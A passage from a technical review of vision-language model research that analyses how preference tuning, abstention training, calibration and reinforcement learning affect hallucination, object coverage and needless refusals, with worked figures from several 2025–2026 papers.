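The last row needs the most caution. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) notes that CLIP's image-matching scores mainly reflect what is linearly available in its features, while a language backbone can also use non-linear patterns. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that the backbones of three CLIP-based models largely compensated when image vectors contained less context from the rest of the picture. A distinction that no probe detects in the encoder's output might therefore appear a few layers into the backbone.

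The researchers could next train a larger, non-linear probe on the first encoder, and then on a second one such as DINOv2. If the probe separates the photographs with the second encoder, at the same resolution and with the same number of examples, the pixels contain the distinction and the first encoder has probably lost it.

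## Preference-tuning experiments

Most preference-tuning experiments on VLMs report that the tuned model hallucinates less. The model may be making better use of the image, or it may just be mentioning fewer things. If it describes a photo of a wet road as "an outdoor scene with trees", it makes no mistake, but it hasn't identified the road. To distinguish these explanations, researchers also have to measure how much of the image the model still describes correctly.

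### What OPA-DPO changed in LLaVA-1.5

Yang and colleagues measured both in their work on OPA-DPO, a method with four steps. LLaVA-1.5 first writes answers to 4,800 questions about images. GPT-4V then scores every sentence for accuracy and rewrites the faulty ones with as few changes as possible. SFT then trains LLaVA-1.5 on the rewritten answers and on reference answers from an existing dataset. Finally, DPO starts from the fine-tuned model and treats the rewritten and reference answers as better than the original ones. This step also trains the model to assign a good answer a higher probability with the intact image than with a copy in which 30% of the pixels are masked.

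The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with a list of the objects in each.

| Training | Descriptions with a hallucination | Mentioned objects that are invented | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 7.7% | 51.6% |
| SFT step only | 23.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% |
| DPO step only | 22.6% | 3.8% | 48.0% |
| Both steps | 11.6% | 2.2% | 47.9% |

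SFT or DPO alone cuts the share of descriptions with a hallucination by about a third. The SFT model mentions slightly more real objects than the original model, while the DPO model mentions fewer. Using both steps cuts hallucinations the most, but the resulting model mentions about as few real objects as the DPO model.

For every 100 real objects in the pictures, the SFT model names about 53 and invents about 3. After the DPO step, it names about 48 and invents about 1, so it loses about five real objects while removing two invented ones. Dropping mentions at random would have removed about 17 real objects for each invented one. The model is therefore fairly selective about what it leaves out, and it must have some indication of which objects are doubtful. That indication might come from the image, or from the text if the model has learned, for instance, that chairs mentioned alongside tables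 are often wrong.

The model sometimes leaves out important details. In one of the published examples, a young man sits on concrete steps looking at his phone, and the fully tuned model's description doesn't mention the phone.

The tuned model's answers were similarly cautious on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects. On the hardest set, where the absent objects would suit the scene, precision rose from 89.10% to 95.61%. Accuracy fell from 84.93% to 82.60%, although Yang and colleagues describe it as unchanged. Half of the 3,000 questions are about objects in the image, so the rates of "yes" answers can be calculated from precision and accuracy. They fell from 79.6% to 68.3% for objects that were present and from 9.7% to 3.1% for absent ones. The tuned model made about 100 fewer false claims and about 170 more false denials. Nearly all of this shift came from the SFT step.

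Signal detection theory can separate a model's ability to tell present objects from absent ones from its readiness to say "yes". It assumes that the model has an internal score for how strongly the image suggests an object, and that it answers "yes" when the score passes a threshold. The scores for present and absent objects form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

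$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of present objects that get a "yes", $F$ is the share of absent objects that get one, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Moving the threshold changes $H$ and $F$ but not $d'$. On the POPE figures, $d'$ rises from 2.12 to 2.34. By this measure the tuned model does distinguish present from absent objects a little better, but most of the change is a higher threshold for saying "yes".

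Yang and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned GPT-4V's corrections. On 200 heavily revised answers, DPO without the SFT step barely changed the average log-probability of the words, while the full method clearly raised it. DPO alone had nonetheless cut hallucinations by a third, presumably by making faulty answers less likely.

The term that compares intact and masked images also encourages caution when weighted heavily. At five times the usual weight, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell further, to 9.3%, but coverage fell to 43.5%. The model also got stuck repeating the last words in about a fifth of the descriptions.

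Yang and colleagues trained their OPA-DPO models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. They added these matrices to the vision encoder and the connector as well as the language backbone, so some of the improvement may come from different visual features rather than from what the language side learned.

### Counting what the model leaves out

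Liu, Wang and colleagues (*OViP*, 2025) found that some methods reduce hallucination by making answers less informative. They therefore score descriptions by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of mentioned objects that are in the image and the share of objects in the image that are mentioned. They also add up the changes in accuracy on four general tests, which include reading text in photographs and answering questions about real scenes. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For the OPA-DPO row, they ran their own test of the model that Yang and colleagues released.

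| Training | Mentioned objects that are invented | Real objects mentioned | F1 | Total change on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 50.0% | 65.0 | |
| OPA-DPO | 2.4% | 45.2% | 61.8 | −11.82 |
| SFT | 3.5% | 50.6% | 66.4 | −8.07 |
| DPO | 3.7% | 48.9% | 64.9 | −3.86 |
| OViP | 4.0% | 51.1% | 66.7 | +0.88 |

OPA-DPO hallucinated the fewest objects but had the lowest F1. It also lost about three points per general test. SFT raised coverage slightly and DPO lowered it, as in Yang and colleagues' own results.

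At these values, one point of coverage raises the F1 score about three and a half times as much as one point of precision. Someone who needs to trust every object in a description might reasonably prefer OPA-DPO despite its lower score. The loss on the general tests is harder to defend, because long descriptions don't raise scores on those tests.

OViP builds its training pairs from the model's current mistakes. The model answers each question 16 times, and a language model scores the answers against a reference. When a good and a bad answer differ enough in score, a language model describes a picture in which the bad answer would be true, and an image generator draws it. Training then favours the good answer over the bad one for the real image. It also makes the good answer more likely with the real image than with the generated one.

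For the wet road, the generated picture would show an actual river. Training has to make "road" less likely for that picture, so answering "road" every time works less well as a shortcut. OViP raised F1 by a modest 1.7 points, but it improved both components of the score without lowering results on the general tests.

### Pairs from crops, erasures and noise

In *P2-DPO*, Zhang and colleagues directly target use failures. The model produces its own training pairs, with no corrections from people or a stronger model. They first instruct the model to locate the part of the image the question is about, and software crops the region where its attention is most concentrated. The preferred answer is what the model writes when it sees the original image with this crop, and the rejected answer is what it writes when the same region is partly erased.

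In a second kind of pair, the rejected answer comes from a noisy copy of the image and the preferred answer from the clean image, with a decoding method that amplifies the difference between the two. Training then teaches the model to prefer the clean-image answer when it is given the noisy copy.

Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA matrices in the language backbone only, so by design the method can repair use failures but not perception failures.

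The most relevant test of P2-DPO uses questions about text in photographs, where the dataset marks the region that contains the answer. It includes only cases in which the model's attention was already much stronger inside this region than outside it. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 66.29% of these correctly. Ordinary DPO on human-corrected pairs left accuracy about the same, at 65.71%, while P2-DPO, which uses pairs that depend on the image, raised it to 70.10%. About 30% of the answers were still wrong after P2-DPO, and some of those may be perception failures even though the model attended to the right region.

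P2-DPO also raised the attention ratio used to select cases, so the three accuracy figures may cover somewhat different questions and not be fully comparable. The headline rise in that ratio, from 14.73 to 18.71, matches the figures for a single layer of the backbone. Averaged over all layers, the ratio rose only from 5.54 to 5.64.

Self-made pairs also contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared their 5,733 pairs with human answers using another model, Qwen3-Max, which flagged 510 as having a poor preferred answer or having the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Their filter removed 236 of these, which leaves about 5% of the final pairs in doubt. However, the pairs are easier to learn from. By the researchers' measure, the original model favoured the rejected answer in only 8.5% of the crop pairs, compared with 68.3% of the human-corrected pairs. The crop pairs therefore mostly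 strengthen preferences the model already had, which suits a use failure but would do little for an error the model makes consistently.

### Questions that assume something false

A question can push a model towards an error. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built the HalluScope benchmark to measure how much. (A July 2026 paper uses the same name for a different tool.) Each image comes with four questions. Three ask whether a particular object is present, using one object that is in the image, a random one that isn't, and an absent one that would suit the scene. The fourth assumes that this last object is present. For example, with a photograph of a baseball game where nobody is wearing a baseball cap, one question asks whether there is a cap, and the fourth asks what logo is on the batter's cap.

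LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly denied that a plausible but absent object was in the image 58.5% of the time when asked directly, but only 5.9% of the time when the question was worded as if the object were present. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so about 80% and 65% of the time, respectively. The image and the missing object are the same in both questions, so the encoder cannot be the cause of the drop.

Khayatan and colleagues also conclude that perception is mostly adequate, because the models do well on present objects and randomly chosen absent ones. This is less convincing, since a model needs very little visual detail to rule out a statue at a baseball game, and its mistakes about the cap could still be perception failures.

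The HalluVL-DPO training method uses generated images. For many of the preference pairs, the model received a true or false hint about which objects were in the picture, and the answers it gave with true hints became the preferred ones. Training used 20,000 pairs and changed only the language backbone.

HalluVL-DPO raised LLaVA's score from 5.9% to 83.5% on HalluScope questions that wrongly assume an object is present. CP-Bench, an older benchmark, also includes questions that correctly assume an object is present. The original LLaVA accepted 100% of the true assumptions and more than 99% of the false ones. After HalluVL-DPO, it accepted 75.5% of the true ones and rejected 71.2% of the false ones, which raised its average accuracy from 50%, no better than guessing, to 73%. Since the encoder didn't change, the model must now be using visual information that it had ignored on such questions,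 which is good evidence that preference tuning can repair a use failure.

As a side effect, the model no longer accepts a quarter of the objects that are really there. The scoring counts "I can't see it" as rejecting the assumption, so some of the change in both directions may be caution rather than outright denial.

The training had a different effect on direct questions. Khayatan and colleagues ran several versions, varying how strongly the two answers in each pair contrasted. In a pair with a clear contrast, one answer mentions an object that the other does not. The last column shows $d'$, calculated from their scores.

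| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Present objects confirmed | Plausible absent objects denied | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 58.5% | 1.85 |
| 9,000 pairs, moderate contrast | 88.4% | 74.8% | 1.86 |
| HalluVL-DPO | 87.4% | 76.5% | 1.87 |
| HalluVL-DPO, clear contrasts weighted more | 84.3% | 81.3% | 1.89 |
| 9,000 pairs, half moderate and half clear | 80.8% | 84.7% | 1.89 |
| 9,000 pairs, clear contrast | 74.7% | 89.0% | 1.89 |

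Preference tuning raises the share of absent objects that the model denies by up to 30 points but barely changes $d'$. All six models are about equally good at telling present objects from absent ones but differ in how readily they say "no". Training on the clear-contrast pairs increases "no" answers the most because so many of the preferred answers in those pairs deny that something is there.

A better threshold still improves accuracy. With a $d'$ of 1.85 and equal numbers of present and absent objects, the highest possible accuracy is about 82%. The original model reached 77% because it answered "yes" too readily, and the tuned models reach 82% or 83%, so changing the threshold further would not help. Further progress on these questions would require features that better separate present from absent objects, or a backbone that makes better use of the existing features.

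Khayatan and colleagues also found that training on preference pairs can unintentionally shorten a model's captions. When only one of the two answers came with a hint, Qwen2-VL's preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. Training on these descriptions alone shortened its captions by more than 70%. Giving hints for both answers made the two lengths nearly equal, and the captions kept more of their detail.

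### Medical images and targeted pairs

DPO comes with extra training on good answers, which may help by itself. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked this by comparing nine versions of DPO with SFT, using data built from the same 10,000 instructions for both. On questions about radiology and pathology images, the medical model LLaVA-Med scored 38.7% before training, 41.0% after SFT and between 39.0% and 42.0% after DPO. A second model, HuatuoGPT-Vision, scored 49.1%, 51.9% and between 49.6% and 53.2% at the same stages. Most of the benefit on these questions apparently came from the extra training rather than the preferences.

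A physician and a medical student then examined longer answers from LLaVA-Med and found severe misreadings of the image in 82.5% of its 40 captions. The share was 85% after SFT and 50% after the better of the two DPO versions they rated. DPO did better than SFT here, but compared with the original model, minor misreadings rose from 7.5% to 30%, and the number of captions with no misreading rose only from four to eight.

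In reports on chest X-rays, the same DPO version reduced severe misreadings from 82.5% to 57.5%, but it also made the model vaguer about location. Raters counted 9 cases in which the original model named too broad an area, such as the right lung when the finding was in its lower lobe, compared with 22 after DPO and 24 after SFT. A vague location is less dangerous than a wrong one, but it doesn't show that the model has found the right lobe.

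Kim and colleagues then built pairs around four kinds of visual error: the wrong type of scan, the wrong side or position, the wrong body part, and a location that is too broad. GPT-4o made each rejected answer by changing only a key term, such as "right" to "left". Training on 10,000 of these pairs raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy to 45.5%, 3.5 points above the best of the nine standard versions. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 69.4% on questions about the type of scan, and from 26.6% to 35.9% on questions about side and position.

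This might work because of how the DPO loss compares the two answers. They are identical up to the word "right", so everything before that word cancels out, and the model cannot reduce the loss by learning the preferred answer's phrasing. The training signal comes from that word and what follows it. Since "right" is correct for some images and "left" for others, the model also cannot do well by favouring one word everywhere.

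A second version of the targeted training contrasted images instead of answers. It trained the model to assign the correct answer a higher probability when shown the original image than when shown a similar one that differed in the chosen respect, and it scored 45.6%. A third version combined both kinds of contrast and scored 45.4%, so each kind worked alone and combining them added nothing. Part of the improvement may also come from the choice of examples, because the SFT comparison used a general sample of instructions, while the targeted pairs all concern the features the questions cover. The scores are for short answers, and the raters did not examine longer descriptions from the targeted models.

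### Results from an old base model

Four of these five experiments use LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. It almost always accepts false assumptions, and its CLIP encoder receives a 336-by-336-pixel image, less than half as wide as the views that some current models use. Such a model has a lot of room for improvement, and gains are generally smaller on the newer models that researchers also tried.

P2-DPO reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination by 9.7 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 36.4% to 26.7%, but by only 4.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. HalluVL-DPO did not improve Qwen2-VL-7B on direct questions about plausible absent objects, where it already scored 85%, but raised its score from 58% to 80% on questions that assumed such objects were present. Evidently, better encoders did not remove the tendency to accept what a question assumes, but preference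 tuning can still reduce it.

The newer models also lost less performance on other tasks. After HalluVL-DPO, LLaVA's score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 65.5% to 62.7%, while Qwen2-VL's rose from 81.1% to 82.2%. But Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so the size of these effects in current models is uncertain.

### Training on details the model cannot see

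The answers used for training can cause hallucinations. The person or stronger model that writes them may see details that the trained model's features don't contain. The trained model then has to learn when to mention something it cannot detect.

Take the 100 photographs with identical features again, 30 of roads and 70 of rivers, and suppose that the training description of every road mentions a white line. If $p$ is the model's probability of mentioning the line, the average SFT loss on this detail is

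$$-0.3\log p-0.7\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p=0.3$, so the trained model adds a white line to 30% of its descriptions, regardless of the photograph. Seven in ten of those lines will be in descriptions of rivers. If the training descriptions had left the line out, the model would not have learned to invent it. DPO can make this worse. If the pairs cover only roads and the preferred description always includes the line, training pushes $p$ towards 1, and the model adds a line to its description of every river too.

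In an early example from 2024, researchers trained a small VLM to imitate 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, which was better at picking out fine detail. The small model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with hallucinated objects rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. This fits the explanation but isn't conclusive, because longer answers also leave more room for ordinary mistakes.

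The newer experiments offer only indirect evidence. In Kim and colleagues' medical study, SFT made LLaVA-Med's captions slightly more complete, but the captions also contradicted the reference captions slightly more often. In Yang and colleagues' study, SFT made LLaVA-1.5's descriptions both more complete and more accurate. One likely reason is that GPT-4V had instructions to stay close to what LLaVA had already written, so most of its corrections probably concerned things that LLaVA could at least partly see. However, GPT-4V could also add missing information where necessary, and some of its corrections contained hallucinations.

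P2-DPO takes the same risk by design. Its noise pairs train the model to give the clean-image answer when it sees only the noisy image. This teaches the model to use weak evidence if the noise has only made a detail fainter, but if the noise has destroyed the detail, the model can only guess from the rest of the scene. Zhang and colleagues report that the tuned model scored over four points higher than the original on POPE under moderate noise. In one of their examples, it correctly states that there is a knife in a degraded picture of a couple cutting a cake, but a knife is a safe guess there even if no trace of it is left in the features. Guessing can't easily explain the whole gain, since POPE also asks about plausible objects that are absent, but the score doesn't separate guessing from better use of weak evidence.

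The crop pairs have a milder version of the problem. The model sees the crop when it writes the preferred answer, but much of the training shows that answer with only the original image. If a line of small print is legible only in the crop, the model learns to state the text without being able to read it.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same descriptions, one with full-size images and one with images shrunk until the small details disappear. If the second copy then invented more small details in full-size photographs, the cause would be the mismatch between the descriptions and what the model could see, since the length and style of the descriptions would be the same for both. The mismatch is hard to avoid in practice because the person or model writing the answers works from the photograph and cannot see the model's visual features.

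## Experiments on teaching a model to say it cannot tell

A model that cannot distinguish wet roads from rivers can still learn that it often gets such photographs wrong. It needs features that differ between the two scenes to choose correctly between "road" and "river", but it can decline by recognising only that a photograph belongs to the confusable group. "I can't tell whether this is a road or a river" is a fair reply to every photograph in that group. Training the language side can therefore teach the model to say it cannot tell, even where such training cannot make its answers more accurate. The training may also make the model decline questions it could have answered.

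### When declining beats guessing

Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p-c(1-p)$$

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=3$ the threshold is 75%. A model should be 70% sure of "river" for the 100 photographs with identical features, so it should decline. If it answered "river" every time, it would gain 70 points and lose 90. With $c=1$ the threshold drops to 50%, and the same answers would earn 40 points. Most benchmarks in effect set $c$ to 0, so a wrong guess loses no points and declining can only lower a model's expected score.

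The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. The DPO-tuned model in the earlier calculation favoured "river" by nearly 5,000 to 1 on the same photographs, so at $c=3$ it would answer every time and lose 20 points overall.

### Preference pairs that reward caution

Preference tuning can teach caution directly by marking the cautious answer as the better one. Xu (2026) tried this in *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift*, using a VLM built around the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Xu first trained the model with SFT on basic tasks such as recognising objects and reading text, then with DPO on roughly 50,000 to 120,000 pairs aimed at reducing hallucination. The rejected answers resemble the preferred ones but add small, plausible errors. In some pairs, the question assumes something false, such as that there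 is a car in a garage that has none, and the preferred answer challenges the assumption.

Three other models then compared the model's answers to about 839 scenarios from before and after the training. GPT-4o preferred the tuned model's answer in 32.9% of them and the earlier model's in 24.7%, a lead of 8.2 points, and called most of the rest ties. The lead was 7.2 points with Gemini-2.5-Flash as judge and 6.2 with Llama 4 Maverick. Excluding ties, the tuned model won 54% to 57% of the comparisons. The gain is consistent but modest, and it isn't clear what produced it, because the judges chose the better answer overall and Xu had also weighted the training data towards longer, more detailed answers.

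In the clearest example, the tuned model declined to name an insect that was too indistinct to identify in a photograph, while a GPT-series model and Gemini Flash each named it. Gemini called it a silverfish under one prompt and a seed bug under another, which suggests that the photograph gave it little evidence for either name. But this is one photograph, and Xu presents such examples as illustrations, not as a benchmark. The paper also reports that the tuned model sometimes gives less detail in highly uncertain cases, much as OPA-DPO's descriptions mentioned fewer real objects. Xu does not measure how often the model declines to name a clearly identifiable insect.

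### Ambiguity that has a right answer

Two benchmarks with "ambiguity" in their titles test whether a model can resolve the ambiguity, and they give it no credit for pointing the ambiguity out.

*TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a text, an image and a sound clip in each of its 327 questions. All three are needed to narrow the possible answers to one. In one example, someone at a table with burnt toast says "that was a really helpful suggestion", and the face and tone of voice show whether the remark is sincere. The questions come in groups that change one element at a time, and a group counts as correct only if the model gets every question in it right.

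| | Single questions | Whole groups |
|---|---|---|
| People, with answer options | 95.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with answer options | 90.4% | 71.2% |
| People, without options | 88.4% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without options | 18.4% | 4.6% |

When questions come without answer options, the scoring counts a refusal as wrong and gives no credit for asking a clarifying question. That is reasonable when the full input determines the answer. But Kang and colleagues also removed the image to make several answers possible, and still required a choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the answer key on 87.1% of these questions, compared with 72.5% for people. Under the rule above, a model that is right 87% of the time should answer even at $c=3$, so an input can leave several answers possible without giving the model a good reason to decline.

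*MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,278 questions in Chinese, English and Malay. Most pair an ambiguous sentence with a clear picture. For instance, "The chicken is ready to eat" comes with a picture of either a cooked chicken or a live one sitting at a table. In the other 372, the text and the picture are both ambiguous, but each resolves the ambiguity in the other. The model must reply with only an option letter, so it cannot ask what the user meant.

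The paper's reported results are inconsistent. In the text, the best model, a version of InternVL2.5-8B, scores 67.0% and GPT-4o scores 53.9%, but in the results table they score 63.3% and 60.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 66.8% when Wang and colleagues prompted it to identify the ambiguity, gather evidence and then answer. Models evidently handle ambiguity better when a prompt directs them to look for it.

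### Correct refusals and needless ones

A test of whether a model declines unanswerable questions must also include questions it should answer. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, but it also labelled almost all of 1,000 ordinary questions unanswerable.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured both kinds of refusal on VAD-R, a benchmark of questions about ordinary photographs. Half the questions ask for something the photograph does not show. To keep models from spotting these by their wording, they removed questions if a classifier could tell from the text alone whether they were answerable. They then tested eight open models and three commercial ones, first by asking each question directly and then by asking whether the image contained enough to answer it.

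| Models and prompt | Unanswerable questions caught | Answerable questions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Open, asked the question | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Commercial, asked the question | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Open, asked if it is answerable | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Commercial, asked if it is answerable | 94.9% | 31.6% |

So the models could often identify the problem but rarely mentioned it unprompted. He and Chen found similar evidence inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A direction in its activations separates answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.90, even when the prompt says nothing about answerability. Yet the model usually answers even when the question is unanswerable. This resembles a use failure, except that the unused information is about whether the evidence is sufficient.

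The Rep2Act training method makes the model output "answerable" or "unanswerable" before anything else. It bases that choice on both the internal signal and the model's ordinary word probabilities, and trains the rest of the reply to agree with it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of questions on which it chose correctly between answering and declining, whether or not its answers were right, rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. The published scores imply that the trained model declined about 86% of unanswerable questions and about 14% of answerable ones. Before training, it declined about 13% of unanswerable questions and almost no answerable ones.

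Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Let $u$ be their share, and assume the model would have been right on every question it needlessly declines. At $c=3$, the training pays off when

$$3\times0.73\,u>0.14\,(1-u)$$

which means when $u$ is above about 6%. It pays off easily on a benchmark where half the questions are unanswerable. For an assistant that meets one such question in a hundred, the needless refusals would cost more than the avoided errors, unless wrong answers were far more harmful.

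Rep2Act also transfers poorly. On two other benchmarks, TUBench and UNK-VQA, it chose correctly between answering and declining 56.8% and 55.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% and 50.6% before training. The AUC of its answerability score fell from 0.93 on VAD-R to 0.57 and 0.58, which is close to guessing. He and Chen still describe the results as effective generalisation because Rep2Act beats most of the alternatives they tried. The model seems to have learned largely to recognise the kinds of missing evidence found in VAD-R.

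Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Dr. No*, that results depend on why a question cannot be answered. They changed LLaVA-1.6's activations as it processed the prompt, without changing its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many components of which only a few are active at once, to find components that were more active when the model correctly declined to answer and others that were more active when it answered correctly. They strengthened the first group and weakened the second. On UNK-VQA, this balanced correct answers and correct refusals better than rejecting low-confidence answers did. The same was true on another benchmark when the question did not fit the image. The method helped less when the question was sound but the right option was missing.

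### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also give an answer with a confidence attached, and leave the user to choose $c$. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train this with reinforcement learning. Part of the reward is a penalty called the Brier score. If $q$ is the stated confidence and $p$ the true chance of being right, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

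The average penalty is smallest when $q=p$. On the photographs with identical features, answering "river" with a stated confidence of 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. The model can learn to state 70% without learning to tell any two of the photographs apart. Because the reward depends on the model's own mistakes, the model could also learn where its features are unreliable. It could not learn this from VAD-R's labels, which depend on what the photograph shows, not on what a particular encoder captures.

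Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested them on 13 benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) fell from 0.421 to 0.098. Part of this drop came from accuracy rising from 51.6% to 72.7%. If the original model was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 94%, and with that confidence unchanged, the rise in accuracy alone would have halved the error to about 0.21. Stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better after training, with the AUC rising from 0.52 to 0.76.

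The model states one confidence for its description of the image and another for its reasoning. No labels exist for the first, so the training estimates it from how much the description's word probabilities change when most of the image is masked and how decisively the model chooses each word. This estimate would fail if the model firmly misread a wet road as a river. The word "river" would depend strongly on the image and the model would choose it decisively, so the training would push its visual confidence up. Only the part of the reward that depends on the final answer would push it down.

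In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested what affects the model's stated confidence by replacing its description of the image with a different one. In the calibrated 4-billion-parameter model, the change in confidence was negligible in 82–90% of comparisons, up from about 40% before calibration. Confidence also did not fall consistently after the model wrote things like "wait" or "let me recheck". Yang and colleagues argue that a model can achieve good average calibration by learning how often it is right on each type of question, without checking each case.

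The warning is fair, but the experiment does not show that the model's confidence is independent of the image. The image stayed in the model's context after the swap, so the model could still have based its confidence on the image patches. The swapping test also used only mathematical questions, and results may differ for photographs of ambiguous scenes.

### When nothing signals doubt

All these methods need something in the model's activations that marks an image as doubtful. Hasanov and colleagues' main version uses this signal directly, intervening more strongly the more active the "decline" components already are. This limits needless refusals, but it also means the method does little for an image that does not activate those components.

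The sign that a model cannot tell seems to be strongest when evidence is plainly missing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that leading VLMs decline when the image or text they need is absent, but try to interpret evidence that is degraded or contradictory. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tests models on spatial questions, where some images hide the relevant objects and others show them from a misleading angle. No model exceeded 55% on both precision (the share of its refusals that fell on images of that type) and recall (the share of those images on which it declined) for either type. The paper points out that a misleading angle does not always justify declining, so low recall on those images is not purely a fault.

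If the wet road's features fall in a region where roads and rivers are often mixed, training can teach the model that "river" is unreliable there. The wet road can be harder to handle when such mixing is rare. Suppose 30 wet roads produce the same features as 9,970 ordinary rivers. The correct confidence in "river" is then 99.7%, and under the rule the model should decline only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 332 times the reward for a right one. A perfectly calibrated model would misread all 30 roads with high confidence. To avoid those errors by declining, it would have to decline on the 9,970 rivers as well.

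The correct confidence also depends on where the photographs come from. If those features nearly always mean a river in holiday pictures but a road in dashboard-camera pictures, a model calibrated on the holiday pictures would be confidently wrong about the dashboard ones.

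## Reinforcement learning experiments

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can raise a VLM's average score on visual benchmarks by ten points or more. Because the reward usually depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it by reading the image more accurately, reasoning better from what it already reads, or stating its answer in the form the checker accepts. Experiments that separate these explanations suggest that reasoning and answer format account for most of the usual gain. RLVR can also teach a model to use its visual features better if it cannot earn the reward on the training questions any other way.

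### What a group of answers can teach

Most RLVR for VLMs uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. As described earlier, GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is the answer's advantage, which applies to every token of that answer. Limits on the size of each update, and often a penalty for diverging from the reference model, keep the changes small.

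If one of eight answers says "road" and is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the seven wrong answers gets −0.38, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. If all eight answers say "river", every advantage is zero. *Perception Before Reasoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the penalty then remains, which pulls the model back towards the reference model.

When the model has a 1% chance of answering "road", the chance that eight answers include it at least once is

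$$1-0.99^8\approx 7.7\%$$

In a single pass over 100 such photographs, about eight groups would contain a correct answer to reinforce, so learning would be slow but possible. Sampling sixteen answers per photograph would raise this share to about 15%. However, StepFun's filter, which uses 24 attempts per question, would discard a question like this about 79% of the time, so many of these photographs would never reach training. Chen and colleagues instead moved nearly 9,000 questions that their model always failed into supervised fine-tuning, where the model can imitate right answers it would not produce itself.

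### Retrying a model's failures

In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a method called PARA (Perception and Reasoning Attribution) to measure what limits a model's performance. They collect the questions the model gets wrong and test it on them again with two kinds of help.

To test perception, two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna, each describe the image in detail without seeing the question. The original model then answers again, once from the description alone and once from the image and description together. To test reasoning, the original model writes the description, also without seeing the question, and the stronger models answer the question from it. A correct answer in this test counts only if the stronger model can also answer correctly from the image. A failure counts as recovered if there is at least one success.

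Yang and colleagues applied PARA to four open models on 17 benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. The table gives the share of failures recovered for two of the models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-4B, better description | Qwen3-VL-4B, stronger reasoning | Gemma-3-27B, better description | Gemma-3-27B, stronger reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench (basic visual abilities) | 42% | 13% | 35% | 16% |
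| RealWorldQA (photographs, many from vehicles) | 46% | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| MME (mixed tasks) | 38% | 47% | 79% | 51% |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 46% | 57% | 47% | 54% |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 15% | 6% | 18% | 9% |
| Average of all 17 | 43% | 36% | 48% | 36% |

The same benchmark can expose different weaknesses in different models. On MME, Qwen3-VL-4B gained more from stronger reasoning, while Gemma gained more from better descriptions. For each of the four models, about 40% of the recoverable failures could be recovered with either kind of help alone, so the two columns overlap. On MathVista, about three-quarters or more of the failures could not be recovered with either kind of help.

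A description from a stronger model may supply some reasoning too. Yang and colleagues tell the describing model not to answer or guess the question, which removes the most obvious leak, but a good description also compares and counts things. In one of their examples, Qwen3-VL-4B describes a grid of shapes without seeing the question, and the description mentions that the bottom row repeats the middle one. If the question were which rows match, that description would already contain the answer. The problem is larger in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), because the captioning model sees the question before it writes.

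Repeated attempts inflate the perception figure as well. A failure can be retried up to four times, with a description from either of two models and with or without the image. Random guessing among four options would recover 68% of failures in four tries. Real retries are far from independent guesses, but some recoveries must be luck. A useful control would retry the failures with the original model's own description, which adds no outside information.

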